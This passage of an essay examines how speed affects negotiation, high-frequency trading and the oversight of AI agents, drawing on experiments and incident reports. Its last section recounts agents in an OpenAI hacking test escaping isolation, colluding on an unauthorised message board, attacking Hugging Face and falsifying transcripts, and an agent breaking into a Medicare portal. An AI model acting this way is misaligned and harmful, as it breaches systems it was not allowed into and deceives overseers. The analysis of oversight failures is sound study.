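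Cole and colleagues found that agents overestimated their scores on unseen cases by an average of 21 points. Giving the agents an extra hour and instructions to check each change against the available cases didn't improve the results. A fast mind could spend subjective years examining the same few facts and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on short questions. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests as they reasoned for longer, but got worse on some tasks designed to expose this weakness. Training may partly explain the weakness. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Longer reasoning made their accuracy collapse before the researchers trained them by rewarding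 good reasoning steps and penalising needless ones. After this training, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 77.1%, at only 35 to 40 tokens.

Extra thinking time need not do harm, because a mind could in principle stop early and keep its first answer. To do so, it would have to recognise when further thought had stopped helping.

### Contests that can change

All these experiments fix the task in advance, and most of the agent tests have no opponent. People in a political or commercial dispute can add resources, bring in an ally or demand a vote on the rules, which a losing chess player can't do. Humans who expected to lose an argument with a fast mind might go to court instead, or cut off its power supply. The fast mind might raise a new issue before they had finished reading about the last one. Negotiation experiments do involve another party who can reject an offer, though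 usually within rules that the experimenter has set.

The tasks are also very short compared with the time a fast mind would have. A mind at *s* = 1,000 could complete 18 subjective hours of work, the longest limit Cole and colleagues set, in about 65 seconds. If its human opponent took a week to decide, it would have 19 subjective years. Nobody has measured how much decisions improve between 18 hours and 19 years of thought.

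## Experiments on reply speed in negotiation

In some of the bargaining models, a fast negotiator wins nearly everything just by making counteroffers sooner. Economists have tested the game behind this prediction on human subjects since the 1980s. In later experiments, researchers studied what the timing of a reply reveals about its sender and how AI agents treat the first offer they receive.

### People in the alternating-offers game

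*Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak's survey of experiments with alternating offers, shows that people follow the theory closely in one version of the game and hardly at all in another. In a 1990 experiment by Weg and colleagues, pairs of subjects divided 60 Israeli shekels, and each player's money lost a fixed percentage of its value in every round without a deal. When the first player's money kept 90% of its value per round and the second player's kept 50%, the theory predicted that the first player would get 91% of the total. With the rates swapped, it predicted 18%. On average, however, the first player got a larger share when its money kept 50% of its value per round than when it kept 90%.

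A rule that both players should end up with equal amounts of money fitted these results much better. Under that rule, the player whose money shrinks faster needs a larger share of the pie. If the pair in the first example agreed after one refusal, the patient player would get 36% and the impatient one 64%. A later experiment that replaced the shrinking money with a risk that the talks would break down had similar results.

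Subjects behaved very differently when each round had a fixed cost. Rapoport and colleagues, also in 1990, had subjects divide 30 shekels while each round cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. In theory, the low-cost player should get almost everything, and once subjects had some experience, low-cost players generally did.

Zwick and Mak explain the difference by what a stubborn player can achieve. If each refusal shrinks the money by a percentage, a weak player who keeps refusing pulls both sides towards zero, where they are equal. With fixed costs, each refusal puts the weak player further behind. Weg and Zwick tested a related idea in 1994 by letting players quit a game over $20 in which each round cost one side $2.00 and the other $0.10. In theory this option changes nothing, because quitting is never profitable. When players could not quit, low-cost players who moved first got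 at least 80% of the money in 59% of games by their third attempt. They never got that much when quitting was allowed, although the high-cost players quit in only four of 108 games.

In these experiments, both players waited through the same rounds and differed only in how much they lost per round. The results are a rough guide to bargaining with a fast mind, because a slow replier is much like an impatient one in the formulas, as long as accepting is instant. They suggest that when delay shrinks the value of a deal, people would refuse the 0.1% share that the theory predicts for them. People paying lawyers by the hour might give in, unless they could walk away.

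How the fast side got its advantage may also matter. Zwick and Mak compare a basketball team with taller players to one that plays downhill on a sloping court, and argue that people accept the first kind of advantage more readily. Quick thinking is like height, while a rule that every offer expires in ten minutes is more like the sloping court, so people would probably resist the rule for longer. But in an experiment by Zwick and Chen, subjects made fewer protest offers when protesting cost them more. With experience, the high-cost players learned to accept unequal splits, while the low-cost players did not learn to demand less.

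### What a slow refusal gives away

A bargainer's hesitation can show how much they want the deal. *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) describes an experiment to measure this, in which sellers offered buyers a voucher. The voucher's value to each buyer was a random number from 0 to 100, which the buyer knew but the seller did not. The buyer had 11 seconds to accept or refuse the seller's price. If the buyer refused, the seller made one last offer, and any gains from it were a fifth smaller.

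Buyers refused fastest when the price was above their value, and took longer to refuse the more they would have gained by accepting. On average, a buyer who valued the voucher at 60 took longer to refuse a price of 40 than one who valued it at 50.

Sellers could profit from knowing how long buyers took to refuse. In one experiment, 66 subjects saw other people's refusal times and set new prices for them. Most of them (57) tended to ask for more after slower refusals. Sellers earned 14.1 units on average with this information, compared with 11.6 in the earlier game without it. In another experiment, 90 subjects bargained live, and in some rounds sellers could see when the buyer decided. The timing had little effect in the first half, apparently because subjects didn't think to use it. In the second half, sellers who could see it earned 13.7 units after a refusal, compared with 10.7 for those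 who could not. Buyers facing sellers who could see it earned 18.4 units instead of 21.1, although that difference could be due to chance.

The buyers only partly learned to disguise their timing. In the second half of the live experiment, they decided faster when the seller could see them, but their times still reflected how much they stood to gain. People also make more mistakes when they decide faster. Experience may not teach people to disguise their timing either. Konovalov and Krajbich cite a study of millions of eBay negotiations in which even experienced sellers took longer to refuse good offers than bad ones.

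Konovalov and Krajbich also calculate what a seller could earn from buyers who cannot disguise their timing. In this simplified model, buyers whose value is below the price always refuse quickly, and the others always answer slowly. The seller should open at 62.5 instead of 45 and cut the price to about 31 after a quick refusal. The seller's expected profit rises by almost 40%, from 22.5 units to about 31.

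An online timestamp records a buyer's four-second pause, so even a slow seller can notice it, but speed helps the seller use the information. At *s* = 1,000, four seconds is more than an hour of subjective time, long enough to compare the pause with everything the buyer has done before. The fast mind's own pauses need not reveal anything, since it can finish thinking almost at once and reply whenever it likes. In a long negotiation, the slow side might therefore reveal information with every reply without getting any in return.

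When Konovalov and Krajbich wanted to hide the buyers' timing in the experiment, they held back every decision until the 11 seconds were over. A ministry that takes six weeks over everything already has this protection. A company could get it by answering all offers at noon the next day, though it would bear any losses from the delay.

In Cramton's model of strategic silence, a long delay suggests that a buyer has little to gain, but in the laboratory it suggested the reverse. Cramton's buyers choose to wait even though waiting loses them money, while the laboratory buyers lost nothing within the 11 seconds and were finding the decision hard. A human who received a late reply from a fast mind would not know which interpretation applied, if either. In a 2006 study of imagined negotiations, which Konovalov and Krajbich also cite, people were more satisfied when the other side accepted their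 offer after a delay than when it accepted immediately. A fast mind that wanted its partners to come back might therefore have to pretend to hesitate before accepting an offer.

### The first proposal to arrive

When several sellers compete for one buyer, a fast reply can win the sale before the others make an offer. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, found a strong effect of this kind among AI agents. They built a simulated market in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. A customer's agent searches for suitable businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. A typical customer wants a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music, and gets no value from a purchase that lacks even one of these. Other customers want home repairs.

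The larger version of the market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, according to Microsoft Research's blog post about the study, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and three smaller models that anyone can download.

The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and they almost never chose the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased toward first proposals, but when hiring contractors it still chose them 60% of the time and third proposals 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe the result as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality.

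That description goes further than the evidence. The ratio compares how often agents chose first and third proposals, not how good those proposals were. If they were equally good, a customer lost nothing by taking the first. There is some indirect evidence of harm. When agents saw 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents who contact more unsuitable businesses are more likely to get a poor proposal early and accept it.

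The experiments counted choices by the order in which proposals arrived, so the results don't show how large a lead a business needs. If only order matters, a tiny lead is worth as much as a long one, as in races between trading firms. A restaurant owner who typed her own proposals would nearly always come last in such a market, and might sell almost nothing even if her food was the cheapest. A customer could prevent this by telling the agent to collect proposals for an hour before choosing.

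### Whether newer models still favour the first offer

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the first-proposal test on models released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from tests that present all the options at once and vary only their order on the page. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 language models 3,600 choices between New York hotels and presented each choice in both orders. Five models, all small, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever it cost. The stronger models, including GPT-5.4, responded mainly to price and quality.

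This does not show that the bias towards early proposals has gone. In Microsoft's study, the order of search results already had fairly little effect on the leading models, but they took whichever proposal came first. A model that compares hotels on a list well may still fail to wait for later offers.

Listing order still affects some recent models. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave models pairs of software tools with identical descriptions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and mini, chose the first-listed tool about 72 percentage points more often than the second, while Anthropic's Claude favoured the second. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shopping agents strongly prefer whatever comes first.

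An early offer can also influence the price without winning the deal. In the simulated markets of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer affected the opening offers of agents on both sides. Agents on the same side had to improve on it, but agents on the other side didn't have that reason to stay near it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that AI agents bargaining over a camera agreed on a lower average price when the buyer made the first offer. In Rubinstein's model, going first is worth very little when replies are quick, so these buyers gained from something the model leaves out. A fast party can usually make the first offer if it wants to, but so can a slow party that has prepared one.

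### Stronger models and faster models

Stronger AI models got better deals in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, in which AI agents bought and sold real belongings for the company's employees. The agents first interviewed the employees about their prices and preferred negotiating style. Anthropic ran four versions of the market. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, every agent in two of them used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model.

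VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that agents using Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more, according to Enterprise DNA, a noticeable gain given that the average deal was worth a little over $20. The Decoder reports that the people who got worse deals were unaware of it.

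Smaller models usually write faster, so the Haiku agents probably replied sooner than the Opus agents and still did worse. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found a similar pattern in the number of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash settled after 5.7 rounds on average as a buyer and got 24% of the gains from trade. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro held out for about seven rounds and got 73% as a seller, although more of its negotiations ended without a deal. Neither experiment separates speed from ability. Pro may have done better because it held out longer, or its understanding of the game may explain both.

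*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) varied the thinking budgets of AI merchants in repeated auctions and found that the budget affected whether they tended to lose sales or charge too little. At a fixed speed, a merchant that thinks more also takes longer to answer, but a faster mind could think more and still answer first.

None of these studies changed only the thinking speed of one side, and none had AI agents bargain with people. Testing the effect of thinking speed alone would not require an emulation. Researchers could give two copies of the same model identical instructions and the same amount of reasoning per offer, run one copy at a hundredth of the other's speed, and let the deal lose value with clock time. In theory, the fast copy should get about 99% of the value if accepting an offer is instant, but about 1% if accepting takes as long as making a counteroffer. An even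 split in both cases would suggest that the models, like most of the people who divided the 60 shekels, take little account of how much each side loses from a delay.

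## Financial markets as a record of what speed is worth

Fast and slow parties have traded on electronic exchanges for more than two decades, with real money at stake and a computer record of every order. Until the early 2000s, people on trading floors handled most trades. Computers then took over. Sandberg notes that trading delays fell from about a second at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. High-frequency trading firms now do much of the trading, using programs that can trade many times a second and usually hold what they buy only briefly. Researchers can measure the speed and earnings of these firms quite precisely.

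### How a fast trader profits from an old price

Exchanges depend on market makers, traders who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a share is worth £10.00, and a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £9.99 or sell 1,000 at £10.01. It earns £10 from each ordinary customer who accepts either offer.

News then arrives that makes the share worth £10.05. Every trading program receives the news at the same moment and interprets it equally well. The market maker's message cancelling its £10.01 offer reaches the exchange 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) later, but a faster firm's order to buy takes only 90. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the faster firm pays £10.01 each for shares worth £10.05 and gains £40 at the market maker's expense.

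Traders call this latency arbitrage. The market maker has to recover the £40, so it widens its spread and charges more to slow investors who weren't competing on speed. If it serves 20 of these customers for every such loss, each must pay about £2 more.

The market maker could not solve the problem just by matching the other firm's speed. If nine equally fast firms tried to buy the old offer while the market maker tried to cancel it, and all ten had the same chance of arriving first, the market maker would lose nine times in ten.

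*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) examines gaps between the prices of two investments that track the same American share index, a futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York. Competition cut the median duration of these gaps from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. A firm that needed 50 milliseconds to react could have caught more than half of the gaps in 2005 but fewer than half in 2011.

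### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Public trading records show who accepted an outdated offer but not who tried and failed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) identifies the losers using all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies over 43 days in 2015. It counts a race when at least two participants went for the same offer almost simultaneously and some succeeded while others failed.

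Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds. The races in an average share took up only 0.043 seconds of the day in total but accounted for 22% of trading by value. In about 4% of races, the message that arrived second won because the exchange's computers happened to process it first.

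Six firms won 82% of the races. They also suffered most of the losses, since they were usually racing one another. Traders outside the top six made 58% of the offers that race winners took, but took only about 20% of those offers themselves. The market maker cancelled in time in only about one race in ten.

The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races added a cost of about £5 for every £100,000 traded outside them. They calculate that ending the races would make trading 17% cheaper for investors, with a range of 7% to 42% depending on how they define a race. Their results imply stakes of about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This extrapolation ignores differences between exchanges and measures what the winners collect before paying for their equipment. Aquilina and colleagues conclude that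 ordinary households saving for retirement need not worry about the cost, but that it is significant for large investors.

Faster traders can beat slower ones almost every time and still make little money. Some dark pools, which are private trading venues, copy their prices from public exchanges, so trades there can happen at outdated prices. A study cited in *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) found that high-frequency traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of these trades. Aquilina and colleagues cite an estimate that the potential profits in British dark pools are only about £4.2 million a year.

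### Rank matters more than speed

A trading firm's earnings depend on whether it is faster than its rivals. In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) followed trading in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured how quickly a firm could make a new trade after another trader accepted one of its offers. The fastest firm's response time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10, while the average across firms stayed near 25 milliseconds.

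A firm's speed rank explained its revenue better than its response time in microseconds did. The five fastest firms, and especially the fastest, earned much more than the others. They made no more per krona traded, so apparently they were no better at judging trades but reached more of the good ones first.

Faster firms might also have been better run. To test this, Baron and colleagues looked at two occasions in 2011 and 2012 when the Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections to its computers. The trading results of firms that then rose in the speed ranking improved relative to those of firms that fell. This is better evidence that speed itself was responsible, although firms chose whether to buy the upgrade and some may also have been improving in other ways.

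A few firms kept most of the revenue throughout the five years, even as new competitors entered. The newcomers tended to be slower, earn less and leave sooner. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014) found a similar concentration among faster firms in an earlier draft on American share-index futures. A human who became ten times faster would still earn nothing from these races, because the programs would arrive first.

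### Whether slow investors are worse off

Slow investors have also gained a lot from computerized trading. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quoted prices more informative. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the move from human to electronic trading lowered costs overall, but say that most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

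Computers can lower trading costs by replacing expensive human market makers, but a race between computers to trade first can raise those costs again. If automation narrowed a spread from 6p to 2p and latency arbitrage then widened it to 2.4p, slow investors would pay much less than they did before automation, but more than they would without the arbitrage.

Speed can also protect market makers by letting them withdraw outdated offers sooner. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by Menkveld and Zoican in which a faster exchange widens the spread only if news arrives often compared with ordinary investors' orders. More speed may therefore affect slow investors differently when they trade a quiet share than when they trade one whose price jumps all day.

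### Crashes too fast for people

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest point. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

The two American market regulators traced the start of the fall to a program selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures for an investment fund. The program based its selling rate on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The Chicago exchange's computers then automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which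 its price began to recover.

Fast trading did not start the collapse, but it left people almost no time to intervene. The pause worked at that speed because people had written the rule in advance. A mind running at *s* = 1,000 would experience a five-second pause as about 83 minutes, so it would have more time to think than the humans watching.

Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011 in which a price moved by more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds. As Sandberg summarises their explanation, markets behave differently when trading programs outnumber distinct strategies and have too little time to process information, because many programs then do the same thing at once. These events ended before people could respond, but the count doesn't establish that competition between fast programs caused all of them. One large order that used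 up all the nearby offers could produce the same pattern.

Fast programs can also misread news. Sandberg gives the example of oil prices jumping in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War, which had taken place 40 years earlier. A trader who stopped to check the date would have acted too late, and once prices were moving, betting against them could be unwise even for someone who knew the tweet was about an old war.

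### Trading halts and deliberate delays

After the 2010 crash, American regulators introduced automatic five-minute trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far too quickly. Sandberg describes such halts, known as circuit-breakers, as governance speeded up to match the machines in one small domain. But a halt rule can stop only the events its writers described, and he warns that it may create a false sense of security. A rule based on price and volume could miss a dangerous change in how shares move together. The five-second pause of 2010 is encouraging, but it is a single case, and nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without it.

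Some exchanges also delay orders deliberately, using what traders call speed bumps. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) lists several, including these:

| Exchange | Introduced | Orders delayed | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors Exchange (IEX), United States | 2013 | All | 350 microseconds |
| TSX Alpha, Canada | 2015 | Those accepting existing offers | 1 to 3 milliseconds |
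| NYSE American, United States | 2017 | All | 350 microseconds |
| Eurex, Germany | 2019 | Those accepting existing offers | 1 or 3 milliseconds |

Delaying every message equally does not change their order, so it can prevent latency arbitrage only if something is exempt, such as price updates that the exchange makes itself. Delaying only some messages can reverse the result of a race. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* gives the example of an exchange that delays everything except cancellations. In the £10.01 example, such a delay of one millisecond would hold the fast firm's order until 1,090 microseconds after the news, and the market maker would have cancelled long before then.

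The measured effects vary. Zhu (2022) found that the IEX delay improved overall market quality while the NYSE American delay made little difference, even though both lasted 350 microseconds. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, compared trades in French share options before and after the Eurex delay, using trades elsewhere as a control, and found that trading on Eurex became easier. According to the consultancy Greenwich, the Canadian regulator could not isolate the effect of the TSX Alpha delay because the exchange had also introduced minimum order sizes. A delay that does not apply to cancellations also has a drawback, since a market maker can withdraw an offer that a slow investor has already tried to accept.

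Delays do not stop firms from seeking tiny advantages. In a 2025 dispute at Eurex, the trading firm Mosaic accused competitors of sending millions of malformed message fragments a second to gain a head start. Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* describes a related practice in which firms begin sending an order before they know whether they want it, then withdraw it nanoseconds later if new information gives them reason to.

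### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. Firms that wanted the £10.01 shares would usually end up in the same batch, where the highest bid would win. Competition would push the price towards £10.05, and most of the £40 would stay with the market maker.

Suppose one trader is a time *d* slower than another, batches last for a time *L*, and news arrives at random. If *d* is shorter than *L*, both orders fall in the same batch with probability

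(*L* − *d*)/*L*.

If orders are processed in batches every tenth of a second, a firm ten microseconds slower than its rival lands in the same batch 99.99% of the time. *Libra* (2019) objects that larger gaps need much longer batches. With two-millisecond batches, a trader one millisecond behind lands in the same batch as its rival only half the time. If a coin toss then decided the winner, rather than price as in the proposed auction, the slower trader would win a quarter of the races. Likewise, a person 250 milliseconds behind a program would need batches of 2.5 seconds to share one with it 90% of the time, and a person who needed a minute to think would need batches of ten minutes. A batch auction at the proposed speed would therefore make fast programs nearly equal to one another, but people still couldn't compete with them.

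In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues also argue that trading in batches would attract more offers, making small flash crashes less likely. Evidence from large exchanges is scarce because, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes, none has adopted the proposal. One London platform runs an auction every few seconds, at random moments.

The recent paper *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* analyses auctions held every second on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency blockchain that otherwise handles transactions in 12-second slots. More frequent auctions leave each offer exposed for less time, but may also attract more traders who want to exploit outdated prices. The paper models the shorter exposure and leaves how many more traders come to future measurement.

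Conventional traders may also still be racing one another. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) finds orders reaching the Chicago futures exchange within microseconds of one another and presents races as the leading explanation. The public data can't confirm this because they omit failed attempts.

### What the programs lack

These trading programs make a narrow kind of decision very quickly. A response in 10 microseconds is about 25,000 times faster than a human reaction of a quarter of a second. An emulation at *s* = 1,000 with ordinary human reflexes would respond in 250 microseconds and lose to the fastest Swedish firm of 2014. A general mind would probably do better to write a trading program and use its extra thinking time to improve the program's strategy than to race against one. The race data provide little evidence about the value of such deliberation.

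Markets are also unusually favourable to speed, because electronic trading has almost no physical bottlenecks. Fast traders profit from people who have chosen to post offers, and a market maker who keeps losing money can charge more or leave.

Humans own the trading programs and, though slower, write the rules and can change them. British regulators obtained the London messages by legal order and could study each race at leisure, much as Hutter imagined outsiders studying recordings of a faster society. Regulators kept their authority despite a very large speed gap because every message passed through an exchange they could regulate. Speed limits would be harder to impose in domains where no single venue handles every action.

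People have been slow to use this authority. The London data date from 2015, but the finished study didn't appear until 2022. Exchanges earn money by selling faster connections, so they and the firms that win races have good reason to oppose a change. But for now, those firms have to hire human lobbyists and wait as long as everyone else for the regulator's decision.

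## AI agents that acted faster than their supervisors responded

Unlike trading programs on an exchange, AI agents can act on many organisations' computers at once, and no single body sees everything they do. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, agents broke into outside systems before the people responsible for the agents or the systems reacted. The published timelines are detailed enough to show which delays the agents' speed caused and which would have happened anyway.

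### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but some communicated, got online and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The times below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Time (UTC, 2026) | Event |
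|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to the agents, and they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff open a security incident after an outage |
| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face |
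| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents first run commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The attack ends after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

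METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In the first three hours after the main message board opened, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, or one every nine seconds. A person who took ten seconds to read each message would have fallen behind. Reading all 70,000 at that rate would take almost five working weeks.

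Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers. They made 7,677 of these on 11 July alone, or about one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The 700 agents averaged only about 25 recorded actions each over four and a half days. The records may be incomplete, but they suggest that much of the pace came from having many agents, as in the Bun port. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. With so many agents, the attack could continue despite those failures because others kept trying different approaches.

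Hugging Face cut off the attackers about 58 hours after they first obtained its internal data, but did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert about something its agents were doing inside OpenAI led the company to discover that the attackers were its own. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the research model that had done most of the attacking until 25 July.

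### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the agents first obtained Hugging Face's data. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the agents' message board, but advised that the test could continue. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not understand why the message board mattered, although another team had seen an agent using it in May.

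Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Two weeks is long enough for people to respond, so the agents' speed does not explain why nobody stopped them. The staff who received the information did not recognise its importance, and it did not reach others who might have.

Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the attack. After the 5 July incident, OpenAI rebuilt the system that the agents had misused and brought it back online early on 6 July. The agents found another way onto the internet within 47 hours. Human staff might have expected the repair to last for months. When hundreds of agents are looking for a way around a repair, people may have to find the next weakness within days, so the agents' speed is a problem even if people respond promptly to every alert.

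OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. The tests ran without those safeguards because researchers wanted to measure the models' full abilities. If the company's own judgment after the event is right, a fast enough monitor already existed and OpenAI had not connected it to these agents.

Hugging Face first learned of the attack through AI-assisted detection. But according to noze, several security tools had produced signals during the attack that nobody combined or treated as urgent enough. An old configuration error had also given a shared account far more access than it needed. Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

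### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was around four or five in the morning in Australia and still 18 June in the United States. The agent reached some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

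Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs, which it began doing after the attack on Hugging Face. The company then waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the wait to "validating and investigating the facts".

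The email arrived at a public address for security tips at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and staff saw it almost 36 hours later. The government checked the inbox only once a day and often received hoaxes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency told the national cyber security centre five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days.

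Speed explains very little of this. If the break-in took an hour, an agent working a thousand times more slowly would have finished in about six weeks, still before OpenAI noticed in August. At a parliamentary hearing covered by Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach at the agency "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He also said OpenAI should have told the affected organisations much sooner, even with partial information.

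According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal was an old system, and the deputy prime minister called the break-in's effect relatively minor. The agency may have had less reason to watch it closely than a system holding patient records. But someone had to notice the break-in before anyone could judge whether it was minor.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

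In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it investigated, banned the accounts it identified and notified the affected organisations. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took, which is the most important delay.

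Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's announcement originally said thousands per second, but the company corrected it the next day.) Several requests per second is far faster than a person can type, but that is the total rate for a system that could run many tasks in parallel.

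The human share of the work limited the campaign's speed. If people did 10% to 20% of the work at their usual pace and the AI did the rest instantly, Amdahl's law implies that the campaign went at most five to ten times as fast as people could have managed alone. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented data. The operators therefore had to check its results, which slowed the attack.

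Unlike in the OpenAI incidents, the people directing these agents wanted the break-ins. The targets and Anthropic, which provided the model, had to catch up. Anthropic could suspend the attackers' accounts, but first had to pick them out from a very large number of ordinary customers. A slower attacker might have been harder to find, because a person working alone rarely sustains several requests per second.

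### How much people can review

METR's investigation shows how difficult it is in practice for investigators to study records at their own pace, even after an incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. If they divided the transcripts among themselves and each worked ten hours a day, they had about eight minutes for each transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long.

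METR gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI. It also could not rule out that its AI reviewers had deliberately misled it, since they ran on one of the two models involved in the attack. The attacking agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although METR found only small-scale cases.

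Hugging Face had an easier task because it mainly needed to establish what the attackers had done to its own systems. It says AI analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company explains that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical, partly because thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones. The first commercial models it tried refused to analyse the attack commands, so it had to use a model on its own computers, which caused a delay unrelated to the attackers' speed.

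Information Age reports that OpenAI was using AI to review about 50 petabytes of data in its wider search for misbehaving agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. If only a thousandth of that data were English text, one person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 66,000 years to read it. Human reviewers can check a sample, or the cases an AI system selects, but the quality of the review then depends on the selection.

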